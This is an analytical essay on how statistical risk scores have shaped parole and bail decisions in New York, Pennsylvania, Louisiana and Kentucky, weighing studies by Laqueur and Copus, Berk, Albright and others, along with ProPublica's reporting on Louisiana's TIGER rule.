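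A sample of denials can't establish that the board ignores COMPAS, because most people denied parole can have low scores even when low scorers are much more likely to be released. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 900 with low scores and 100 with high ones, and the board releases 60% of the low scorers and 10% of the high scorers. Low scorers are then six times as likely to be released, but they still make up 360 of the 450 denials, or 80%.

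The sample is also unusual because the transcripts came from the Parole Preparation Project, a group that helps prisoners, and because people serving life have mostly committed very serious crimes, as Heller and colleagues acknowledge. The transcripts span 13 years, according to *New York's Parole System Is Broken* (Dholakia, 2022), so many of the decisions may predate the 2017 duty to explain.

The transcripts are better evidence about the board's stated reasons. Only 3% of the denials that cited public safety involved a high score for violence and arrest. Commissioners may have had reasons for concern that COMPAS missed, but Heller and colleagues found that commissioners seldom explained them.

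### Comparing the board with a prediction model

Laqueur and Copus included releases as well as denials, and compared the board's decisions with predictions from their own model, which the commissioners never saw. The study therefore measures how closely the decisions followed risk, wherever the board got its information, but not the influence of COMPAS.

The model's training data cover 4,168 men whom the board paroled from 2012 to 2015, when it released about 20% of applicants. The model uses 91 facts about each man, such as his age, sentence and arrest history, to predict his chance of any arrest, and of an arrest for a violent felony, within three years of release. It combines several standard statistical methods and gives more weight to those that do best on men left out of the training data. On the accuracy measure used for the pretrial tools, it scored 0.79 for any arrest and 0.72 for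 arrest for a violent felony.

The men the board denied parole had much the same spread of predicted risk as the men it released. Laqueur and Copus estimate that 35% would have been arrested again within three years if the board had released everyone, compared with 31% of the men it did release. For violent felonies, the figures are 8% and 6.9%. If these estimates are right, the board's selection did very little to reduce arrests among the people it released.

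The model was trained only on released men, so it could underestimate the risk of denied men if they were riskier than their records suggested. Laqueur and Copus checked for this selective labels problem in three ways.

The analysis began with 3,642 men who had a second hearing after a denial. A separate model, trained to predict the board's decisions, had given these men an average 20% chance of release at the first hearing. If the board had denied them because of damaging information outside the records, it should have released far fewer than 20% at the second hearing, but it released 24%. This is only modest evidence against that explanation, because the hearings were usually two years apart and some of the men may have improved in between.

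A more direct check used 6,784 men to whom the board had denied parole and who later left prison when their sentences expired. The model predicted their overall arrest rate accurately but underestimated their violent arrest rate, which was 11.7% rather than the predicted 9%.

The last check used a sudden change in the board's leniency. The release rate rose to 31% in 2017, after critical press coverage in 2016 and the appointment of six new commissioners in June 2017. Many of the men released that year would probably have stayed in prison under the earlier board. Of all the men released in 2017, 17.6% were arrested within a year, compared with a predicted 15%. If the extra men released, about 35% of the group, accounted for the whole difference, their arrest rate was about 50% higher than predicted.

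Laqueur and Copus therefore recalculated their results assuming that men denied parole were up to twice as risky as the model predicted. The table shows their estimates of what the board could have achieved in 2015 by releasing the lowest-risk men first.

| | Actual | If the predictions are right | If denied men are twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release rate, with arrest rates no higher | 20% | 80% | 49% |
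| Any arrest, with the same number released | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrest, with the same number released | 6% | 2% | 3% |

Even on the cautious assumption, the board could have more than doubled its release rate. The researchers also calculate that it could have eliminated the racial gap in release rates with almost no reduction in total releases.

The arrest rate in the first row is the share of released men who have a new arrest, so releasing more men produces more arrests even if the rate stays the same. Out of 1,000 applicants, the board released about 200, and about 66 had an arrest within three years. If it had released 490 with the same arrest rate, about 162 would have. Most of these men eventually leave prison, so many of the additional arrests might have happened later anyway, but the estimate doesn't mean that the number of crimes would have stayed the same.

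The board's release rate has risen since those years. It reached about 44% in 2018, and Heller and colleagues give 40% for 2019 and 41% for 2020. Laqueur and Copus calculate that the 2018 rate could still have been almost 50% higher on the cautious assumption. The duty to explain took effect three months after the new commissioners arrived, so it is hard to say how much it contributed to the rise. The board also decides a smaller share of releases than it used to. *New dashboard tracks shift in New York prison releases*, a 2026 report by Fingerlakes1.com, shows that by May 2026 conditional release, which doesn't require the board to grant parole, had overtaken parole as the most common way out of prison.

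### When a departure from risk is not an error

The board can reply that New York law never required it to release people in order of risk, and Laqueur and Copus largely accept this. They describe their estimates as a judgment on both the law and the board, and they can't tell whether commissioners predict risk poorly or care more about something else.

The paper's figures suggest that commissioners care about more than risk. Only about 1% of the men paroled after a second-degree murder conviction were arrested for a violent offence after release, compared with almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. A board that cared only about risk would make most of the murderers among the first to be released. The paper's counts imply that people convicted of murder won parole in about 25% of their hearings, not much above the 20% for everyone. The board seems to have given little weight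 to their low risk of committing another violent crime.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what parole is for. If its only purpose is to protect the public, releasing the burglar and keeping the murderer makes no sense. But the choice is defensible if the board should also decide whether 25 years is enough punishment for a murder, and the statute's language about the seriousness of the crime supports that view. Heller and colleagues object that the sentencing judge already considered seriousness when setting the minimum term. This is a good argument for changing the law to create a presumption of release, as they propose, but *Montane* allows the board to count seriousness again.

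The reply is weaker for denials based on public safety, which are claims about risk that evidence can contradict. It also doesn't cover commissioners who deny parole because they fear the press coverage if a released murderer kills again. Laqueur and Copus think this fear may explain some of the pattern, but their data can't distinguish it from a sincere belief in punishment.

### Pennsylvania: the same release rate, but perhaps different people

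*An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk 2016, published in a journal in 2017) compares decisions made with a score to decisions made without one in Pennsylvania, which neither New York study does. The state had ordered a review of its parole system in 2008 after parolees shot and killed two police officers, and Berk's team later built a forecasting model for the parole board.

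The model forecasts whether a prisoner will be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for another crime, or not arrested. Board members saw the forecast and a label rating its reliability as low, medium or high. They already had an older risk assessment, parole guidelines and the prisoner's file. The study therefore tests the effect of adding one more forecast, and can't show what happens when a board gets risk information for the first time.

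In the second half of 2012, staff were still introducing the system and couldn't prepare every forecast before the hearing. Whether the board had a forecast depended mainly on timing, which Berk treats as close to random assignment. Staff still produced the late forecasts, so he could also see what the board would have been told in those cases. His main analysis covers 14,283 first hearings, held when prisoners had served their minimum terms.

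Prisoners with and without a forecast were similar on most measures but differed widely in offence type. Across all types of hearing, 54% of those with a forecast were serving time for a violent offence, compared with 34% of those without. Berk and Fink (2016), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions*, explain that board members interview only violent offenders and received the forecasts first. Hearing examiners, who interview the non-violent offenders, began receiving them in March 2013. The groups therefore also differed in who made the decision, and Berk reports results for violent and non-violent offenders separately.

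The board paroled 62% of people without a forecast and 58% of people with one. Berk considers the difference too small to matter, and about half of it could be due to the forecast group's share of violent offenders, which was 20 percentage points higher. The board paroled violent offenders about 10 percentage points less often than others, so the higher share should lower the group's release rate by about 2 points.

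The table shows the share paroled among people whose forecasts had high reliability.

| Forecast | Non-violent offence, board had no forecast | Non-violent offence, board had forecast | Violent offence, board had no forecast | Violent offence, board had forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |
| Non-violent arrest | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| Violent arrest | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

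The board favoured people with a "no arrest" forecast even when it hadn't seen the forecast, presumably because the model used much of the same information as the board.

There was a notable difference among non-violent offenders who were predicted to be arrested for violence: their parole rate was 54% without the forecast and 39% with it. A forecast should matter most for this group, because their convictions don't suggest a risk of violence. But the table doesn't give the group's size, so the drop could be partly chance, and Berk concludes that the overall patterns of release did not change.

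Berk then examined whether the forecasts had changed which people the board released. He trained a model to imitate the board's decisions in cases with forecasts and applied it to 5,153 cases without them. The model predicted denial for 17% of the people the board had paroled, and parole for 48% of those it had denied. Berk warns against taking these figures literally, but infers that a substantial number of decisions might well have been different with forecasts.

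The figures are weaker evidence than they look. With a parole rate of 62%, they imply that the model's predictions differed from the board's decisions in about 29% of cases. Berk reports that his models reproduced the board's decisions only about 70% of the time, so they would differ in about 30% of cases even if the forecasts had no influence.

Berk and Fink use a better method. They trained one model on decisions made with forecasts and another on decisions made without them, then compared their predictions for the same people. Both models make errors, but this comparison doesn't count every error as a changed decision. Among people for whom the no-forecast model predicted parole, the other model predicted denial for 11%. Among those for whom the no-forecast model predicted denial, the other predicted parole for 18%. Overall, about 13% of predictions differed. Some of that difference is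 probably noise, since two models trained on different cases will never agree perfectly, so 13% is best read as a rough upper figure for the share of decisions that forecasts changed.

Still, these estimates show why the release rate alone is a poor measure of the forecasts' influence. Suppose the board would parole 62 of 100 applicants without forecasts. If 11% of those 62 lose parole and 18% of the other 38 gain it, about 7 people move in each direction. The release rate stays at 62%, even though about 14 people have a different outcome.

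### Whether re-arrests fell

If the board did start releasing different people, fewer of them might have been arrested afterwards. Berk tested this with a cut-off design, but the cut-off was a date instead of a risk score like the 14 points in Kentucky. He compared people paroled in 2011 and 2012, mostly before the forecasts, with people paroled in 2013, following each for two years. The sample was 10,381 people released after a first hearing. For violent arrests he estimated

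$$\log\frac{P(\text{violent arrest})}{P(\text{no arrest})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{After}+\beta_2\,\text{Date}$$

with a matching equation for non-violent arrests. "After" is 1 for hearings held once most cases had forecasts, and 0 before. The date term captures any steady trend, so $\beta_1$ measures a sudden jump when the forecasts arrived.

The odds of a violent arrest, relative to no arrest, fell by 34%, and the odds of a non-violent arrest fell by 19%. Using Berk's starting values, this means that the share of parolees arrested for violence while under supervision fell from about 3.3% to 2.3%, and the share arrested for something else fell from about 31% to 27%. That would be a large benefit from adding a forecast to a file.

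The result depends on the trend in arrests being a straight line on the log-odds scale over the full three years. Cut-off studies usually rely on cases near the threshold, where the shape of the trend hardly matters, but Berk had too few of them. When he tried curved trends, the estimates stayed about the same size, but their margins of error grew sharply. As Berk and Fink note, the date and the before-or-after variable were correlated above 0.8, so it is hard to separate a jump from a gradual change.

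It also assumes that nothing else reduced re-arrests around the same time. Berk wrote in the working paper that he knew of no such event. In a note in the 2017 journal version of *An impact assessment of machine learning risk forecasts on parole board decisions*, he credits a reviewer with pointing out that the state's Justice Reinvestment Initiative, a set of corrections reforms, may have had an influence. Changes in how officers supervised parolees could have had a similar effect.

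The benefit did not clearly extend to other prisoners. Berk and Fink ran the same analysis for three more groups: prisoners on a special track for non-violent offenders, people the board had previously denied parole, and people returned to prison after an earlier parole. None of the changes was statistically significant, and in the last group both kinds of arrest went up. These groups were smaller, so the analysis could have missed a real benefit.

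The size of the drop is also hard to reconcile with the modest change in decisions. If 7 of every 62 parolees (11%) were people the board would previously have denied, their arrest rate would have to be about 45 percentage points below that of the people they replaced to lower the overall rate by 5 points. In Berk's simulation, the two groups differed much less, with the model forecasting no arrest for 37% of the people who would gain parole and 30% of those who would lose it.

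Berk anticipates the objection that the drop is too good to be true. He answers that the decision data come from the months when the board was only starting to use the forecasts, while the arrest data cover a longer period, and the board may well have relied on the forecasts more later. He also suggests that training mattered. Before and during the rollout, board members learned why the forecasts were needed and how to use them, which may have led them to read the rest of the file more carefully at every hearing, with or without a forecast. If so, the comparison of hearings in 2012 would miss the effect of the training, and the before-and-after comparison of arrests would count it as an effect of the forecasts.

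## Louisiana: a parole law that made the score decisive

Since August 2024, Louisiana's parole board has been able to parole only people whom a computerised tool called TIGER rates as low risk. Boards in Alabama, New York and Pennsylvania can release someone despite a high risk score. Seven national experts told ProPublica, which investigated the law in 2025 with the Louisiana newsroom Verite News, that no other state uses risk scores to exclude large groups of prisoners from parole automatically.

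### A tool for choosing rehabilitation programmes

TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Ed Shihadeh, a sociologist at Louisiana State University (LSU), and Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who also taught there, developed it with the state corrections department, using $1.75 million in federal money. Nordyke told ProPublica that prisons were supposed to give the most counselling, therapy and job training to the people most likely to reoffend. A 2017 grant from the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance was meant to pay for services for 1,000 people at moderate to high risk in ten parishes (Louisiana's counties). The 2024 law bars people with those ratings from parole.

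ProPublica reports that the score uses a person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana-related convictions and earlier parole revocations. A prisoner can't change any of these, and ProPublica reports that the score doesn't reflect what he does in prison to rehabilitate himself. That is a reasonable design for a tool that assigns people to classes, because staff have to decide who should take a class before anyone has finished it.

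It is less clear whether anything in prison affects the score. Under the state's parole rules, as published by Justia, the assessment uses both "static and dynamic factors", and dynamic factors can change. These may affect only TIGER's separate rating of a prisoner's needs, such as drug treatment. But misconduct might also raise the risk score, since ProPublica attributes one man's moderate rating partly to his write-ups for contraband, which included a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar.

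The developers used 15 years of data on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana prisons. The selective labels problem is probably milder here than at bail hearings, because most prisoners are eventually released. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) reports that TIGER is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the 13-question tool it replaced, but doesn't define accuracy. Shihadeh called 62% "about a coin flip", so he may have meant the measure on which 0.5 is chance. If so, a randomly chosen reoffender would have a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 80% of the time, which is better than the pretrial tools.

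Even then, the figure wouldn't show what share of people rated moderate reoffend, which matters most under the 2024 law. If 40 in 100 would reoffend, the law also denies parole to the other 60.

The published accuracy figures come from the developers, although the 2017 grant called for an independent evaluation. Tim Reling, a researcher working on separate versions for men and women, told LSU that his team uses ten-fold cross-validation. They split past cases into ten parts, fit the model on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat this until they have tested it on every part. This is a good check against a model that fits only the cases it was built on, but it can't show whether the model still works for people released years later under different laws.

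### Six years as one factor among several

Louisiana began using TIGER in parole decisions in 2018, and its developers welcomed this. Nordyke had already used a low-risk score to help Andrew Hundley win parole in 2016, after Hundley had served 19 years of a life sentence he began at 15 for second-degree murder. In 2021, LSU advertised the tool as a guide to who should or shouldn't be released. Nordyke's complaint is that TIGER was not supposed to be a punitive tool for keeping people in prison. That is consistent with how he had used it, but it would go too far to say that TIGER was never meant for parole.

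Former board members told ProPublica that they had treated the score differently, and that some colleagues refused to parole anyone above low risk. Tony Marabella, a former judge, gave more weight to a prisoner's disciplinary record and completed programmes, and said he "wasn't going to throw them out" over a moderate score.

In 2021 the board considered Alonzo Allen, who had a moderate score and was serving 40 years for drug and gun offences. His warden praised his work on his addictions. Board member Alvin Roche' asked, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" The board voted unanimously to release Allen, and nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. The case shows the board acting on information that was not in the score, but one success story chosen by reporters is little evidence that the board's overrides were usually right.

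### What the 2024 laws changed

Governor Jeff Landry, a Republican who had campaigned against early release, opened a special legislative session on crime in early 2024. One of the resulting laws, the Louisiana Legislature's *Parole ineligibility* (2024), ended parole for nearly everyone whose offence was on or after August 1 of that year. Most of the exceptions are for people who were under 18 at the time of the crime. The statute uses the date of the offence as the cut-off, though some news reports give the date of conviction. Most people imprisoned for offences since the cut-off can't get parole, whatever their TIGER score.

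The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) made a low-risk rating a condition of parole for people with earlier offences. The old law had already given the rating some legal force. Prisoners who were rated low risk and met several other conditions needed only two votes from a three-member panel, while everyone else needed all three.

| Prisoner | Votes needed before August 2024 | Votes needed since |
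|---|---|---|
| Low risk, other conditions met | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low risk, other conditions not met | 3 of 3 | Parole not allowed |
| Moderate or high risk | 3 of 3 | Parole not allowed |

(Prisoners convicted of sex offences needed a unanimous vote even before the change.)

The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024) lists the other conditions. A prisoner must have no major disciplinary offence in the past 36 months, up from 12, and must complete 100 hours of pre-release programming where the prison offers it. He must also finish any drug treatment he needs and complete a literacy, education or job course. Meeting all these conditions can't make up for a moderate score, but a low-risk prisoner can still fail on any of them, so ProPublica isn't quite right to call TIGER the sole measure of parole eligibility.

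A prisoner rated moderate risk therefore cannot get parole. A prisoner rated low risk who is otherwise qualified gets a hearing, but any panel member can still block his release.

The law requires a low-risk rating from "a validated risk assessment instrument" approved by the corrections secretary, but it doesn't name TIGER or set a cut-off. The line between "low" and "moderate" on a tool for assigning services thus became the cut-off for parole eligibility, and the corrections department could presumably move it without a vote in the legislature. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole states in *Parole Eligibility and Types of Parole* (2024) that it has no authority over who is eligible.

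The board's guidance does not reflect the law. Seven weeks after the law took effect, the Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *Parole Decisions* (2024) still listed the risk score as one of several things that the board "will consider", and called its guidelines "an aid in the parole decision process". The board's *Parole in Louisiana* (2026), a leaflet for the public, encourages prisoners to show the board through therapy and hard work that they are a low risk to society. It doesn't mention the score, even though a prisoner with a moderate rating could follow this advice for years and never get a hearing.

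### Calvin Alexander's cancelled hearing

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges and had a parole hearing in September 2024. According to ProPublica, his disciplinary record was clean, and he had trained in a trade, signed up for drug treatment and attended anger management classes. His daughter had prepared a room for him in her New Orleans home.

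Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to Alexander that he was no longer eligible, because TIGER had rated him a moderate risk. Earlier parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and decades ago he had violated his parole on a 1994 drug possession conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew. None of the inputs that ProPublica lists reflects his present age, his blindness or his years of classes. He said officials told him he could do nothing to change the score.

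Allen had the same TIGER rating and a similar criminal history, but his hearing was three years before the law took effect, and he persuaded the board to grant him parole. Alexander might not have succeeded, especially since the board now grants parole in only about a quarter of hearings, but the rule kept him from trying, with about five years of his sentence left.

The 2024 law made errors in TIGER more serious, though TIGER itself didn't have to change. When staff used the score to assign programmes, a man wrongly rated moderate might have had to attend unnecessary counselling. While the score was advisory at parole hearings, he could tell the board why it was wrong. Under the new law, the same error can keep him in prison for years. The score also leaves out rehabilitation. That was harmless when staff used it to choose classes, but now a prisoner rated moderate remains ineligible for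 parole even if he completes every class.

The same is true of possible racial bias. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, told ProPublica that using work history penalises people from poor areas. She argued that counting drug convictions penalises Black people, who use drugs at about the same rate as white people but are arrested more often because police patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily. A board with discretion could give less weight to an old marijuana conviction. Louisiana's rule comes close to the hypothetical one in Chouldechova's calculation, in which everyone above a cut-off gets the heavier penalty. Any racial gap in TIGER's false positive rate would therefore lead directly to a gap in who can apply for parole. ProPublica doesn't break the scores down by race, so the size of any gap is unclear.

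### How much of the fall in parole comes from the score

About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, were rated moderate or high risk in 2025. The rule affects fewer people than that, because many of them could not have applied for parole anyway. Even so, the number of people paroled has fallen sharply, according to ProPublica's analysis of the board's data.

| | Two years before Landry took office | His first two years | Change |
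|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 1,785 | 714 | −60% |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 | −78% |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 26% | −22 points |

If the board had still granted parole in 48% of its 714 hearings, it would have released about 343 people. The lower grant rate accounts for the rest of the drop, from 343 to 185.

The combination of unanimous votes and new members explains the lower grant rate better than the score rule does. By removing moderate- and high-risk applicants, the rule should, if anything, have left the board with people it was more willing to release. But a panel that must be unanimous can't grant parole more often than its strictest member votes for it. Landry has appointed five of the seven members, and two of them, Carolyn Stapleton and Steve Prator, vote for parole in only about 21% of cases.

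Tyrone Charles, who was serving 50 years for an armed robbery he committed at 20, was denied parole at 53 because Prator cast the only vote against him. Charles presumably had a low-risk score, since he could not have had a hearing without one.

The drop in hearings has several causes too. The three-year conduct rule disqualified some people, and longer waits after a denial kept others from reapplying. Hearings were also falling before Landry took office, by 40% between 2016 and 2023, or about 7% a year. At that pace the two-year total would have gone from 1,785 to about 1,540, so most of the drop to 714 needs another explanation. (A 2017 law had temporarily increased the number of people eligible, so the underlying decline may have been steeper by 2024.)

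Only one published figure isolates the effect of the score rule. The board told ProPublica that it cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores between August 1 and December 13, 2024, or about 16 a month. In the two years before Landry, it held about 74 hearings a month. If the board would have paroled between 26% and 48% of the people whose hearings it cancelled, the rule prevented 18 to 34 releases. Paroles fell from 32 a month in 2023 to 6 a month after the law took effect, which amounts to about 115 fewer paroles over the same four and a half months. The cancelled hearings therefore explain perhaps 15% to 30% of the drop.

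This rough estimate leaves out people who had no hearing scheduled because their scores already ruled them out, and it may include some who would also have failed the conduct rule. Still, it suggests that the score rule was an important cause of the decline in parole but probably not the main one in those first months.

### The state's explanation and later changes

Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, told ProPublica that the 2024 laws were one of several reasons for the decline. The 2017 law had made more non-violent offenders eligible, and once the board had dealt with them, a larger share of the remaining prisoners had committed violent or sexual crimes. He said this left the board with "more complex cases". This is plausible and fits the fall in hearings that began in 2020, but it doesn't explain why the board cancelled hearings it had already scheduled.

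Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, defended the score rule as a way to clear unrealistic applications so that the board could get to the most deserving prisoners. However, the long decline in hearings makes a growing backlog unlikely. Landry argued that the people being released kept coming back to prison, but 22.2% of parolees returned within five years, compared with 40.3% of people who served their full sentences. This gap weakens the claim that parole was the problem, though it doesn't prove that parole prevents crime, since boards try to pick the safer prisoners. A better test of the score rule would be the reoffending rate among moderate-risk prisoners whom the board paroled between 2018 and 2024. ProPublica's reports don't give this rate, and the corrections department did not answer its questions about TIGER.

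Several legal scholars think the rule may be unconstitutional, because the US Constitution forbids laws that make a sentence harsher after the fact. Sonja Starr, of the University of Chicago Law School, told ProPublica that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence, and that a score prisoners can't improve takes that chance away. The state could reply that parole was always discretionary and that no prisoner had a right to it. No court appears to have ruled on the question. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, May 2026) still treated the rule as in force.

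The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 208* (2025) kept the low-risk condition for ordinary parole but made one exception. It created a separate panel to release prisoners for deportation, whatever their scores or disciplinary records. ProPublica reported that the panel heard nine cases in August 2025 and granted parole in all of them, though only one of the men was otherwise eligible. One had served less than two years of a 13-year sentence for negligent homicide and obstruction of justice.

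Abbott said parole for deportation is "fundamentally different" from releasing someone who has shown he is ready to live in the community. The exception fits a concern for public safety in Louisiana if the men stay abroad, but a prosecutor who supports the programme worried that some might quickly return.

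## Kentucky: the separate effects of bail scores and bail recommendations

Kentucky had used pretrial risk scores since 1976 when its legislature attached a recommendation to them in June 2011. The scoring method stayed the same, so researchers can try to separate the recommendation's influence from the score's. The parole cases don't allow this because Alabama's worksheet produces points and a recommendation together, while New York's COMPAS scores come with no recommendation.

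### Twelve questions and a phone call

The state's pretrial services agency built its own tool, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, from its court records. After police booked a defendant into jail, an agency officer interviewed the defendant and answered twelve yes-or-no questions. McKay (2025) lists the points used to score the answers from March 2011 to July 2013 in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

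| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| No verified local address, or less than 12 months in the area | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 |
| Earlier missed date in a criminal traffic case | 1 |
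| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent conviction | 1 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

Suppose police arrest a woman for shoplifting. She has a full-time job but moved to the area six months ago (2 points). She has three misdemeanour convictions for drug possession in the past five years, which count once as convictions (2) and again as a history of drug abuse (2), and she missed a court date in one of those cases (2). Her total is 8, so she is rated a moderate risk. If she had another case pending, she would get 7 more points and be rated a high risk.

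Within 24 hours of booking, the officer phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and got a bail decision in a few minutes. The defendant wasn't on the call, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charge. Judges heard the risk level but not the points, so they could not tell a defendant with 6 points from one with 13.

The judge's main choice was whether to require money for release. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant who can't raise the money can't use a bondsman. McKay describes a man arrested in Fayette County in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man couldn't pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

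### What the legislature changed

House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011, required judges to consider the risk level, which officers had previously been free to leave out of these calls. The law also recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, and Albright notes that a couple of words, such as "flight risk", were enough. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had chosen not to set money bail in only about 31% of those. The legislators' recommendation therefore differed from judges' earlier practice in more than two-thirds of these cases.

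### A large early effect that faded

Megan Stevenson, the economist who criticised Louisiana's tool, wrote the first study of the reform, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). It compared trends in bail decisions before and after the law. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). Judges then gradually returned to their old habits.

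The 13-point rise led to a much smaller increase in releases from jail. In *Roadblock to Reform* (2018), published by the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac reported that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 points. They calculated that it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation, and concluded that the reform had "little to no impact" on incarceration.

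The two increases differ partly because many defendants pay their bail. If following every recommendation would have released everyone at low or moderate risk, a possible gain of 37 points implies that about 63% were already being released. Judges had set no money bail for only about 31%, so roughly another third were presumably paying for their release. Dropping the money requirement for these defendants saved them money but didn't change the jail population. The same limit applies to Albright's results, which measure whether judges required money, not whether defendants were released.

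The averages also conceal what the American Constitution Society brief calls "tremendous variation" between judges in how closely they followed the recommendations.

### Separating the advice from the score

Stevenson estimated the effect of the whole reform. Albright's April 2025 paper tries to isolate the effect of the recommendation, using more than 130,000 first bail decisions from March 18, 2011 to June 30, 2013. The same facts always produced the same score during that period, because the agency had changed the points on March 18 (a pending case went from 5 points to 7, for example) and did not replace the tool with the Public Safety Assessment until July 2013.

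Under House Bill 463, police also had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which could have changed which defendants judges saw. Albright therefore keeps only offences for which police could make an arrest both before and after the law.

The first comparison uses high-risk defendants as the control group because they never received a recommendation. The law increased decisions without money bail by 15 to 16 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, a rise of about 50% from a starting rate of 31%. The new rate was roughly 47%, so judges were still overriding the recommendation in about half of cases.

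Albright finds no sign that the two groups' rates were diverging before the law, but has less than twelve weeks of data from that period. High-risk defendants also make up only a tenth of cases and are very different from people with no record.

The second comparison, of people near the 13-to-14 cut-off, avoids some of this. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Part of that gap comes from the change of label and from earlier felony convictions, which about 60% of people just above the cut-off had, compared with 40% just below. Albright therefore subtracts the gap that existed before the law.

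| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Only 16% of people who scored 14 avoided money bail, so an extra 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%. The first comparison gives a larger increase for people who scored exactly 13, about 10 percentage points on a base of 18%. Both methods show that the law made judges more lenient near the cut-off, but the size of that effect is less certain.

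### Had judges been using the scores already?

Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also made the risk level a required part of the call. Any judges who had never asked for the level before June 2011 began receiving it and the recommendation on the same day.

Albright estimates how often judges used the risk label before the law from the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. After the law, when judges had to consider the label, being "low" instead of "moderate" raised a defendant's chance of avoiding money bail by 9.9 percentage points. Before the law, the gap was 7.9 points. If judges who heard the label reacted to it equally strongly in both periods, they must have used it in about 80% of the earlier cases (7.9/9.9).

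That leaves 20% of cases in which the law may have introduced the label as well as the advice. Let $L$ be the effect, in percentage points, of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". The effect of the recommendation, $R$, is then

$$R = 6.2 - 0.20 \times L$$

Albright can't measure $L$ directly but can set an upper limit on it. The gap at the upper cut-off before the law was 6.5 points. Even if the label caused the whole gap through only 80% of cases, $L$ would be 6.5/0.80, or 8.1 points. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

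This range corrects the 40% estimate for people near the cut-off, not the 50% estimate for everyone at low or moderate risk. It is calculated as if the measured gaps were exact, even though the gaps from before the law rest on those same few weeks of data, so it isn't a margin of error. The 80% is approximate, because the 2-point difference at the lower cut-off isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Albright's estimate for cases near the cut-off also fell as the paper developed, from 50% in a March 2024 version, the figure McKay repeats, to 40% in another version.

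A further check uses defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and scored zero, which means they had a settled address, a means of support and no convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. A judge would know within seconds that they were low risk without hearing it from the officer, so the label should have given judges no new information. These cases are 7% of the data. Before the law, 66% of them ended without money bail, and the law raised that rate by 14 to 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants.

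This result is harder to attribute to the label than the result at the cut-off is, and it doesn't require an estimate of how often judges used the levels. But the control group is again high-risk defendants, who have almost nothing in common with first-time defendants on minor charges. If something else in mid-2011 had made judges more lenient only in minor cases, the estimated effect of the recommendation would include that change.

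### Beliefs about risk, or fear of blame

A recommendation could change a judge's decision by changing what she believes about the defendant. A recommendation to release without money bail implies that the defendant is at low or moderate risk, so a judge who didn't know this might worry less. But a judge who had already heard the risk level would learn nothing new from the recommendation, so under this explanation her decision shouldn't change.

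Albright's alternative is that the recommendation makes a visible mistake less costly to the judge. If she sets no money bail and the defendant commits a crime, people may blame her. If she sets money bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have behaved, so a needless detention rarely looks like a mistake. In Albright's model, she requires money when

$$P(\text{detained}) \times C_{\text{detention}} < P(\text{misconduct}) \times C_{\text{blame}}$$

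The left side is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, multiplied by the burden on the judge of detaining someone. The right side is the chance of a new arrest or missed court date if the judge doesn't require money bail, multiplied by the harm to the judge from the resulting blame.

Suppose money bail would keep a defendant in jail half the time, he has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and the judge regards blame as four times as bad as a detention. The left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so she requires money. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. Because she can say she followed the state's advice, she regards blame as only twice as bad as a detention. The right side falls to 0.4 and she releases him without requiring money, although she still thinks his chance of misconduct is 20%. As Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient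 choice may go to the legislature".

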